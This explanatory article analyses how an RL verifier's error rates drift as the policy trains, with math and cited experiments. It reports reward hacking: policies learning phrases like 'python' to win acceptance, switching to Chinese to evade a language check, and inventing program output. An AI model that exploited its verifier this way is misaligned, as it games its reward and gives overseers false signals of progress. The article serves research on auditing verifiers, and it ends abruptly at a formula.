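# How a verifier's error rates change during reinforcement learning, and how to track them

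## What a verifier's error rates are, and why they depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by rewarding the answers that pass an automatic check. The check is called the verifier, and the model being trained is called the policy. The verifier can be a rule that compares a final answer with an answer key, a set of tests that a program must pass, or a second language model that grades the answer. RLVR became common first in mathematics and programming and has since spread to medicine, science and open-ended writing.

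A verifier passes some wrong answers and fails some correct ones. To measure how often, a team can run an audit, in which they sample answers, obtain a better judgement of each (the reference verdict) from people, a stronger test suite or a panel of judges, and count the disagreements. The resulting error rates depend on the sampled answers as well as the verifier, and training changes the answers the policy produces. An unchanged verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers before training may accept 50% of them a few hundred steps later.

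### One training step

Write π₀ for the policy at the start of training and πₜ for the policy after t steps. A step begins with a prompt, say an arithmetic problem. The policy samples a group of answers to it, and the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). The training algorithm then compares each answer with its group. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the result of this comparison is the answer's advantage:

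advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The next step samples from the updated policy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, and smaller experiments use four or eight.

Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, both correct. Each of the two gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the other six gets −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, all three accepted answers get +1.29 and the remaining five get −0.77. The wrong answer is then reinforced as strongly as the correct ones, which are reinforced less than before. If all eight answers get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier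 errors, points out that GRPO thus amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

Different types of verifier make different errors. The rule checker in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) extracts the final answer from a box that the model has to put it in, parses it with a symbolic mathematics library and tests whether it equals the answer key. Checkers of this type mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of an angle written as 0.5π where the key has 90°, and "3 hours" where the key has "180 minutes".

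Test suites tend to err the other way, by accepting incorrect programs. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, while an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. A program can pass the three tests and still fail on inputs those tests don't cover. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) uses this gap between the two suites in its training experiments.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge answers to medical and science questions. Each question has a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria marked as met. The most common mistake, about a third of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria classified in the paper, was to credit a criterion that asks for two things when the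 answer contained only one. Because a rubric's total reward is not a plain yes or no, the verdict to audit is the one on each criterion.

### The rates as averages over the policy's answers

Let c = 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not, and V = 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. With prompts from the training set and answers from πₜ, four averages describe the situation at step t:

- p = E[c], the share of the policy's answers that are correct;
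- recall, or true-positive rate, TPR = E[V | c = 1], the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts;
- false-positive rate, FPR = E[V | c = 0], the share of incorrect answers that it accepts;
- precision = E[c | V = 1], the share of accepted answers that are correct.

The false-negative rate (FNR) is one minus recall. In an audit, counts replace the expectations, so *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the number of accepted incorrect answers divided by the number of all incorrect answers. All these rates depend on the policy because it supplies the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had the same verifiers judge answers from 15 models and found that the measured rates varied with the model that wrote the answers.

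Published error rates can use different denominators, so they are not always directly comparable. For GPT-4o-mini as a judge of medical answers, Mahmoud and colleagues report 82.9% agreement with their reference panel, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all criteria. The FPR as defined here divides by the unmet criteria only, so it would be higher than 10.3%.

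Precision follows from the other three numbers:

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, and the policy improves from 20% to 80% correct. The table gives the counts for 1,000 answers. The last row shows the case where the FPR rises tenfold, to 0.5, as the policy improves.

| p | FPR | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share accepted | Precision |
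|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 180 | 40 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 720 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 720 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers, yet its precision has risen from 0.82 to 0.88. A team that tracked only precision would see this improvement but miss the rise in FPR, which shows that the verifier has become much worse at rejecting wrong answers.

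Precision can improve during training even as the verifier's FPR rises. The odds that an accepted answer is correct equal (TPR/FPR) × p/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the policy's answers that are correct. If p rises from 20% to 80%, the second factor grows sixteenfold. With TPR fixed, the FPR would also have to rise sixteenfold, from 0.05 to 0.8, to return precision to its starting value.

The share of accepted answers is the average reward, the only quantity that a training run displays without an audit. This share is higher in the last row than in the row above. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes the general point that acceptance can rise together with the hacked share, which is the paper's term for one minus precision.

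### What can move the rates

These numbers can change when there is a change in the share of correct answers, the kinds of correct or incorrect answers, or the verifier itself.

A change in p alone changes precision but not TPR or FPR, so precision is a poor basis for comparing verifiers across training runs. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained one policy against a small judging model and another against a larger one. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the small one had lower precision. They decline to conclude that the small judge was intrinsically less precise, because each judge graded only its own policy's answers and the policies differed in quality. Having both judges grade the same answers would have settled whether the small one was less precise.

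TPR and FPR change when the mix of answers within the correct and wrong groups changes. The FPR is the average of the verifier's acceptance rates for each kind of wrong answer, weighted by how common that kind is among all wrong answers. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers and every wrong answer that contains a certain keyword. Its FPR is about 0.05 if 3% of the wrong answers contain the keyword, and 0.5 if 49% do. This is the tenfold rise in the table, and it happens without any change in how the verifier treats each individual answer. Moya and colleagues base their theory on the same idea, with fixed sets of correct answers and accepted errors that the policy samples at changing frequencies.

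The mix of answers can also change without the policy learning any new writing habit. A policy that has learned the easy problems makes its remaining mistakes on the hard ones, and some of its correct answers now come from problems it could not solve before. Verifiers make more errors on such answers. Zhou and colleagues studied judging models that have no answer key, and in Gupta and Joshi's summary of their results, the judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. As the answering model got stronger, the share of its wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17, so the judge's FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect in a widely used rule checker, whose average recall was 0.92 on the answers of two models that reason at length, well below its recall on weaker models. These comparisons are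 all between different finished models, so they make a similar change within one training run plausible but do not measure it.

Finally, someone may change the verifier by updating the judging model, rewording its prompt, or adjusting how the checker extracts the answer. Even small settings can matter a great deal. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all of them mathematically identical to the key. Some methods change the verifier on purpose. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's recent answers, because the old reward model may no longer be adequate for the current policy. The effect of changing the verifier is easy to isolate by running both versions on the same stored answers, since any difference in the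 results then comes from the verifier.

### Random and systematic errors

Whether the policy can influence TPR and FPR depends on the type of error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on the prompt or anything else about the answer. The usual model reverses the correct verdict with a fixed probability. The policy cannot learn to exploit such errors, so TPR and FPR stay constant throughout training. Precision still changes with p, as in the first two rows of the table.

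Most theory of noisy rewards assumes errors of this type. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarizes them in one number, J = TPR − FPR. If J is positive, the policy learns and the noise mainly slows it down, but if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate its output. The example verifier's J falls from 0.85 at the start to 0.4 in the last row. Under the random-error model, this drop could not occur, because neither rate would change.

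A systematic error depends on a property of the prompt or the answer, such as a keyword, a format or a language. The policy may learn to trigger or avoid the error, which changes the verifier's error rates. Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with known flaws to study this. One rejected every correct answer written in English, so its FNR began close to 1, then fell quickly as the policy found ways around the language check. Another accepted wrong results that were numerically close to the right one, and its FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50.

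The MBPP tests in Zhang's experiment accept the same wrong program every time it appears, so the error is systematic, but whether a policy comes to write that program more often has to be measured. Experiments with injected noise can't show this if they redraw the noise each time a prompt repeats. Plesner and colleagues redrew it this way, and they note that their controlled runs do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots.

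### Covariate shift and label shift

Covariate shift and label shift are two simple ways in which data can change. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the correct label for each input stays the same. An input here is a prompt together with an answer, so πₜ produces some pairs more often than π₀ did, but whether a given pair is correct does not change. Under label shift, the share of correct answers changes while the mix of answers within the correct group and within the incorrect group stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but it looks the same on an X-ray.

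A fixed classifier provably keeps its TPR and FPR under label shift, as in the first two rows of the table. In medicine, label shift and covariate shift are competing assumptions, because an X-ray does not fully determine the diagnosis. With a verifier, the prompt and answer together do determine correctness, so label shift is a special and much more demanding case of covariate shift. It fails as soon as the policy starts making a new kind of error. Old labels can be used for a newer policy through importance weighting under covariate shift, or through inference from the pass rate under label shift.

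### The reference verdict can err too

All four rates depend on knowing which answers are correct, but in practice an audit has only the reference verdict. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels and compared 1,000 of them with human judgements. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.93. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models, which they describe as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. When tracking wrongly credited criteria, they counted only those that all three models rejected, so these figures are lower bounds.

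Using MBPP+ as the reference, Zhang found 2,821 apparent false positives among the rewarded solutions from one model family. A closer audit under written rules confirmed only 47.57% of them as wrong code, so an FPR computed from the raw disagreements would have been far too high.

Errors in the reference can also make a verifier's measured error rates drift when its true rates are constant. Suppose the reference for the earlier verifier, which has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, independently of the verifier, and makes no other mistakes. The FPR measured in the audit is then 0.054 at p = 0.2 and 0.11 at p = 0.8. It rises because incorrect answers become scarcer, so correct answers mislabelled as incorrect make up a larger share of the group from which the FPR is calculated.

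## How training changes the error rates

Training makes the answers a verifier accepts more likely and the answers it rejects less likely, whether or not the verifier was right. This alone can change the verifier's error rates, and in a simplified case we can calculate by how much.

### A calculation for one prompt

Many training runs subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), how far one policy's distribution of answers lies from another's. For a given prompt x, training then looks for the policy π that maximizes

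E[V] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

To find it, define π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(V/β) / Z, where y is an answer, V is its verdict and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* turns the objective into β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical, so the maximum lies at π = π*. If training has reached this optimum by step t, then

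πₜ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(V/β)

V is either 0 or 1. A rejected answer therefore keeps its old weight, and an accepted answer has its weight multiplied by k = exp(1/β). Now take only the incorrect answers to this prompt. At the start, a share FPR₀ of them was accepted and a share 1 − FPR₀ was rejected. After reweighting,

new FPR = FPR₀ · k / (FPR₀ · k + 1 − FPR₀)

The same formula holds for recall, with TPR₀ in place of FPR₀. Training multiplies both the odds that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and the odds that it accepts a correct one by k. At 1/β = 5, k is about 148, so an FPR of 1% becomes 60% and a recall of 80% becomes 99.8%.

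Precision on this prompt does not change, because it depends on the ratio of accepted correct answers to accepted incorrect ones, and both have grown by the same factor. The table follows a prompt on which 20% of the answers are correct at the start. The first row is π₀, and in each later row the penalty is weaker and the policy is further from π₀.

| 1/β | FPR | Recall | TPR − FPR | Share correct | Precision |
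|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.800 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.952 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.916 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.967 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.988 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.952 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.998 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.952 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.952 |

The verifier separates correct from incorrect answers slightly better at first, because recall rises faster than the FPR. Later it hardly separates them at all. By then it accepts nearly everything the policy writes, and the share of correct answers has stopped just below 0.952, the precision at the start. The share cannot exceed that value, because correct and incorrect answers earn the same reward once accepted. The policy doesn't have to move very far for this to happen, since it is only 1.6 nats from π₀ at 1/β = 5.

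### Precision over many prompts

An audit normally pools answers from many prompts, and pooled precision can fall even if precision on each prompt stays the same. Suppose a training set has one easy prompt and one hard prompt, sampled equally often, and 1/β is again 5.

| Prompt | Accepted at the start | Accepted after training | Precision at the start | Precision after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
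| Easy | 90% | 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hard | 2% | 75.2% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Pooled | 46% | 87.6% | 0.975 | 0.69 |

At the start, only 2% of the accepted answers come from the hard prompt, so the verifier's poor precision on that prompt has little effect on its overall precision. After training, that share is 43%. Of all the answers to the hard prompt, 53% are now wrong but accepted, up from 1.4%. The reward curve still looks like success, because the average reward has nearly doubled and most of the gain comes from a problem that the policy could not solve before.

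Pooled precision can also rise if the verifier is most reliable when accepting answers to prompts where it accepts few. This is less likely, because verifiers make more errors on hard problems.

The pooled FPR and pooled recall cannot fall in this calculation. On every prompt, the probability of each accepted answer rises or stays the same, and the probability of each rejected answer falls or stays the same. Over the whole training set, accepted wrong answers therefore become more common and rejected wrong answers less common, and the same holds for correct answers. If an audit of a real run finds that the FPR has fallen, something outside the calculation must have caused it.

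### What the calculation leaves out

The formula gives every accepted answer its full increase, however rare the answer was, but an actual training run learns only from the answers it samples. If the verifier accepts 2% of the answers to a prompt, a group of eight contains at least one accepted answer about 15% of the time, and the other groups contribute nothing. If it accepts one answer in 10,000, fewer than one group in a thousand contains an accepted answer. The hard prompt in the example could therefore stay near 2% for a long time, and a run may never sample the answers that would expose a serious flaw in the verifier. *Rate or Fate?* shows that, in its model of GRPO, training cannot create a type of answer that has zero probability at the start.

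The optimum also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two accepted answers, but GRPO may not. In the same model of GRPO, the type of correct answer that was most common at the start eventually replaces all other correct types. If the same happens when some accepted answers are wrong, precision on a single prompt would move towards 1 if the most common accepted answer at the start was right, and towards 0 if it was wrong.

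The formula treats each prompt and each answer separately. Its biggest omission is that a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit that earns reward on one prompt becomes more common on others, including prompts where the policy had never shown it. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers imitate running a program, and the verifier accepts all of these although all are wrong. The other 99% are ordinary answers, of which 20% are correct and accepted. Under the formula, imitation can never exceed 4.8% of all answers, which is its share of the accepted answers at the start. Suppose instead that the policy can change only how often it uses each style, because learning to calculate better takes longer. Imitation earns an average reward of 1 and the ordinary style earns 0.2, so the odds of imitation grow by a factor of exp(0.8/β). Imitation then makes up 36% of answers at 1/β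 = 5 and close to 100% under a weaker penalty.

Real policies are somewhere between these two versions. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, training with separate answers can stop short of full accuracy but cannot make the policy worse, while training with shared habits can make it worse.

### Random errors and the sign of TPR − FPR

Both calculations assume that the verifier always gives a particular answer the same verdict. *Rate or Fate?* assumes random errors instead and reaches a far more optimistic conclusion about verifiers that are better than chance.

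Its argument starts with the advantage. A correct answer has an expected reward of TPR and an incorrect one has an expected reward of FPR. GRPO subtracts the same mean from both and divides by the same standard deviation σ. On average, therefore, the advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of an incorrect one by J/σ, where J = TPR − FPR. Let b be the share of incorrect answers to a prompt and η the learning rate. If one treats training as continuous and averages out the sampling, b changes at the rate

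db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b² · (1 − b)²

Everything on the right side of the equation apart from J is positive as long as the policy still gives both correct and incorrect answers, so the sign of J determines whether b shrinks towards 0 or grows towards 1. If J is zero, b doesn't change systematically. The equation has the same form as the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which types with above-average fitness become more common.

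In this theory, false negatives slow training more than false positives do late in training. Without false negatives, b eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², even if there are false positives, but with any false negatives it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Near the end, almost all answers are correct, and a verifier with false negatives still rejects some of them at random, so much of the variation in reward is unrelated to correctness.

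Rad and co-authors tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs and corrupting the rewards at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero. This is good evidence for the threshold, but the noise was synthetic, so the experiment can't show that real verifiers behave this way.

The exponential formula leads to the same threshold if the verifier draws its errors afresh each time. All correct answers then have the same expected reward and get the same weight, exp(TPR/β), and all incorrect ones get exp(FPR/β). TPR and FPR don't change, and the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by exp(J/β). For the verifier in the first table, the share of correct answers rises from 20% to 93% at 1/β = 5, compared with 92% for persistent errors. Up to this point, the accuracy curves for the two kinds of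 error are almost indistinguishable. As the penalty weakens further, accuracy approaches 100% with random errors but levels off at 95.2% with persistent ones.

*Rate or Fate?* notes that TPR and FPR may drift as the policy changes, and that its equation then gives the direction of learning at each moment. But with drifting rates, its long-run conclusion that noise affects only the speed of learning no longer holds. That conclusion requires J to stay away from zero, and in the first table J falls from 0.79 to 0.08 without any change in the verifier. A J measured on π₀ therefore describes the first steps of training and may be a poor guide to the rest.

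### Tracking how common an error becomes

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing what can change error rates. A trait is any property that a model's outputs may or may not show. The framework describes how a trait's rate changes during reinforcement learning by quantifying the training pressures that act on it. Researchers can then measure and compare explanations that had been mostly verbal. The team is mainly concerned with misaligned traits, but "contains a phrase that fools the judge" is also a trait in this sense.

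A separate work gives an exact formula for the total change in a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each pair of prompt and answer a trait score s. They define ω as the probability of the answer after an update divided by its probability before. The average of s over the new policy's answers equals the average of ω·s over the old policy's answers, and ω itself averages 1, so

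change in the average of s = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation, also from evolutionary biology. A trait becomes more common when the answers that show it tend to gain probability, for whatever reason.

Applied to the incorrect answers alone, the same algebra gives the change in the false-positive rate:

FPRₜ₊₁ − FPRₜ = Cov(ω, V | c = 0) / E[ω | c = 0]

The FPR rises if updates increase the probability of accepted wrong answers relative to rejected wrong ones. A false positive directly causes such an update, but a habit that spreads for unrelated reasons can also raise the FPR. The formula holds for a fixed verifier. Replacing the verifier between two steps changes the scores of existing answers, and the Price equation accounts for this change with a second term.

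Soubki and colleagues tested their equation with an error-free reward, given only for correct answers. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, and each prompt included a remark that another person had suggested one of the options. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test. The covariance, summed over the updates, closely matched the measured change.

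This matters for audits because the policy's wrong answers changed even though every verdict in those runs was correct. After training, many of the wrong answers agreed with the prompt's suggestion. A judge biased toward suggested answers would have had a higher FPR on the trained models than on the original one, even if it had played no part in the training.

How far a rare habit can spread probably depends on how many prompts it earns reward on. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a mathematical toy model in which reasoning about how to get reward can come to dominate even from a very low starting probability, if training is diverse enough. A reader's comment on the post adds that learning in one environment must also carry over to others. By analogy, exploitation of a flaw that works on every prompt, such as a phrase that always convinces the judge, could spread further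 than exploitation of a flaw in a single task's tests, though this is still a conjecture for verifier errors.

### Errors injected into an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues followed the error rates through training on a controlled task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so the team always had the correct verdict and could add whatever flaw they wanted to study. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a correct verifier.

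Each step used 256 answers, or rollouts, four for each of 64 prompts. No prompt came up twice. The team computed the FPR and FNR from these same answers, so they in effect audited every answer of the run, which is rarely possible outside such a setting. The estimate for a single step can still be rough. When 90% of the answers are correct, only about 26 wrong ones remain to estimate the FPR from, so a true rate of 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

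The experiments included several systematic errors as well as random ones. One verifier accepted wrong results with a relative error below a threshold of 0.1 or 1. Another accepted any answer that contained a specific word, either "Certainly" or "python". The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions after training.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
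| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts results within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did little damage, as the theory of random errors predicts. Systematic flaws did much more damage, even when they caused few false acceptances at the start. By about step 50, the near-miss flaw had pushed the FPR close to 1. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the advantages vanished and accuracy levelled off, much as in the last rows of the first table.

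The "python" result differs because accuracy fell far below its starting level. Every correct answer still earned reward, so reweighting separate answers could not have caused the drop. The models had learned to write lines of code followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to their usual solutions. With "Certainly", they began with that word and then solved the problem mostly correctly. The effect of a flaw therefore depended on the behaviour that came with the trigger.

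### Which triggers a policy learns

To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger as the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had under a correct verifier. It is positive if these answers tend to be better than the other answers to the same prompt, and negative if they tend to be worse.

They sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-token phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. Then they trained about 60 separate models, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing one of the phrases. The phrase's initial frequency and the sign of its conditional advantage largely explained the results. Four of the runs illustrate this pattern.

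| Phrase | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | Share correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

"Reason step by" is part of the prompt, and the model trained with it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "To the result" occurs naturally in a worked sum, so the model could use it constantly and still calculate correctly. The rarer "add the first" spread because it appeared with correct solutions. "Let me verify" was about as rare but appeared with worse solutions, and it disappeared before the policy could exploit it.

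An initial audit could measure both quantities for a flaw the team already knows about, but not for an unknown one. "Rare" here means about one answer in twenty, and these runs provide no evidence about triggers that occur once in 10,000 answers.

A flaw that one policy never exploits may also harm the training of another. When the team trained an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using the verifier with the "python" flaw, the model never wrote the word. The FPR stayed at zero, and training went about as well as with a correct verifier. The near-miss flaw was worse for this model than for the other two. The model's accuracy collapsed at every threshold except the smallest, 0.0001, probably because it could produce nearly correct results from the start and earned no extra reward for improving on them. Auditing a verifier on one model's answers therefore gives only weak evidence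 of how the verifier will behave when training another model.

Some flaws were hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain interval, the FPR mostly stayed below 0.3. It rose to about 0.5 for wide intervals, and it was also higher for intervals around 300, the average length that answers reached under a correct verifier.

The trigger's reliability also mattered. When "python" triggered acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models no longer exploited it, probably because correct answers always earned reward. Once the policy got more than half of its sums right, calculating earned more reward on average than using the trigger.

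### A narrower flaw that did more harm

The near-miss verifier accepted results on both sides of the right one. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted region to cover only results that were too high, or only results that were too low. This verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, so its FPR started lower. The FPR still rose to nearly 1, and accuracy ended up worse than with the wider region, especially for OLMo.

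They suggest that the one-sided reward pushes the policy to over- or underestimate. If the accepted region is symmetric, a policy that can't calculate exactly does best to aim at the right result, since a small miss in either direction still gets reward. If the verifier accepts only high results, a small miss on the low side gets nothing, so the policy gets more reward by aiming too high.

Choosing the verifier with the lower initial FPR would have been a mistake here. The initial FPR measures the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts at the start, but not the effect of training on those answers.

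### False negatives that disappear

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed training. One verifier rejected correct answers that used a common piece of formula markup. The models stopped using that markup and then learned almost as well as with a correct verifier. OLMo reached 93.0% and Qwen reached 85.2%.

When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen started answering in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misclassify its text. Both changes reduced false negatives and so raised recall, but neither made the answers better for an English-speaking user. A rise in recall during training can mean that the policy has adapted to what the verifier accepts, and auditors can't detect this if they record only the rates.

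A policy can avoid a false negative only if the verifier accepts some other correct answer to the same prompt. If the verifier rejects every answer in one subject area, training reinforces nothing in that area, and as Egashira and colleagues point out, training on it can at best plateau. In the exponential formula, this means TPR₀ = 0, and the TPR stays at zero for any k.

The team planted all these flaws, and most were cruder than those of a real verifier. The main pattern still held when they repeated the experiments with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. These experiments show how far the error rates can move, but they don't establish how far the rates usually move. The error rates of naturally flawed judges have also drifted during training, but in one run on code tests the false-positive share stayed flat.

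### Alternating with a correct verifier

As a remedy, the same team tried using the correct verifier at regular intervals and the flawed one for the other steps. In the runs that had levelled off early, using the correct verifier for one step in ten was mostly enough for accuracy to reach a similar level to clean training, though it rose late. The "python" run still collapsed at that frequency, only a little more slowly. It needed the correct verifier every second step to avoid collapsing.

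In most of these runs, the FPR on the flawed steps still rose to 1. The policies kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct calculation. The verifier then accepted every answer on the flawed steps, so all advantages there were zero and the policies learned only from the correct steps. Accuracy could therefore be good even with an FPR near 1, but the flawed verifier no longer contributed to it.

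The remedy also needs many correct verdicts. With 256 answers per step, a 500-step run needs 12,800 correct verdicts if one step in ten uses them, and 64,000 if one in two does. A program that checks the sums can supply them with almost no effort, but having people supply them would be a large labelling project.

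## Training runs in which verifier errors grew

Outside simple arithmetic, collecting a correct verdict for every answer usually takes too much work, so researchers audit samples during training. Several teams that did this found that the verifier's errors grew as training went on.

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked judge models that grade medical and science answers against rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with different policies and a different reference judge. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), another version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*, examined verifiers for mathematics. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward that uses the policy's own majority answer in place of an answer key. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking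 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge known biases and recorded when the policy began to exploit them.

| Study | Main policy | Verifier | Reference verdict | Measured | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B with a rubric | Three frontier models | Every 25 steps | Share of newly credited criteria that all three reject |
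| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini with a rubric | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Every 20 steps | Gap between the two judges' scores |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Rule checker plus a 1.5-billion-parameter judge | GPT-4o | At each saved checkpoint | Gap between training reward and reference reward |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Majority vote among the policy's answers | Answer key | During training | Share of rewards that are correct |
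| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-27B plus a bonus for a planted bias | The same judge without the bonus | At each training step | Score gap, and share of high-scoring answers that show the bias |

None of these quantities is the FPR, but some of them constrain it. If p is the share of correct answers, the gap between the average reward and the average reference reward is

gap = FPR · (1 − p) − (1 − TPR) · p

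This gap is the share of all answers that the verifier wrongly accepts minus the share that it wrongly rejects, so the two can cancel. At p = 0.5, a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a gap of zero, although one verdict in ten is wrong. A large gap is more informative, because the FPR must be at least gap/(1 − p). The same holds for rubrics if one counts criteria, weighted by importance, instead of answers.

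### Rubric judges before training

Mahmoud and colleagues first audited several candidate judges on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) as percentages of all criteria. The judge agreed with the majority on the rest.

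| Judge | Medical FP | Science FP | Medical FN | Science FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

To convert these shares into an FPR and a recall, we need to know what fraction of the criteria the panel accepted. If the panel accepted 30% of the science criteria, for example, GPT-4o-mini had an FPR of 28% and a recall of 85%, and GPT-OSS-120B had an FPR of 8% and a recall of 92%.

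The team chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is one reason developers often use weak judges in training. The team trained the policy with GRPO four times, once for each combination of judge and subject, and kept all other settings the same.

### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can reflect better answers, more mistakes by the judge, or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the policy had only just begun to satisfy in the training judge's view. Every 25 steps, they graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts per subject. For each criterion, let

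- N = 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and 0 otherwise;
- U = 1 if all three panel models reject it at this checkpoint, and 0 otherwise;
- w = the criterion's weight in the rubric.

Summing over all prompts and criteria gives

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·U / Σ w·N

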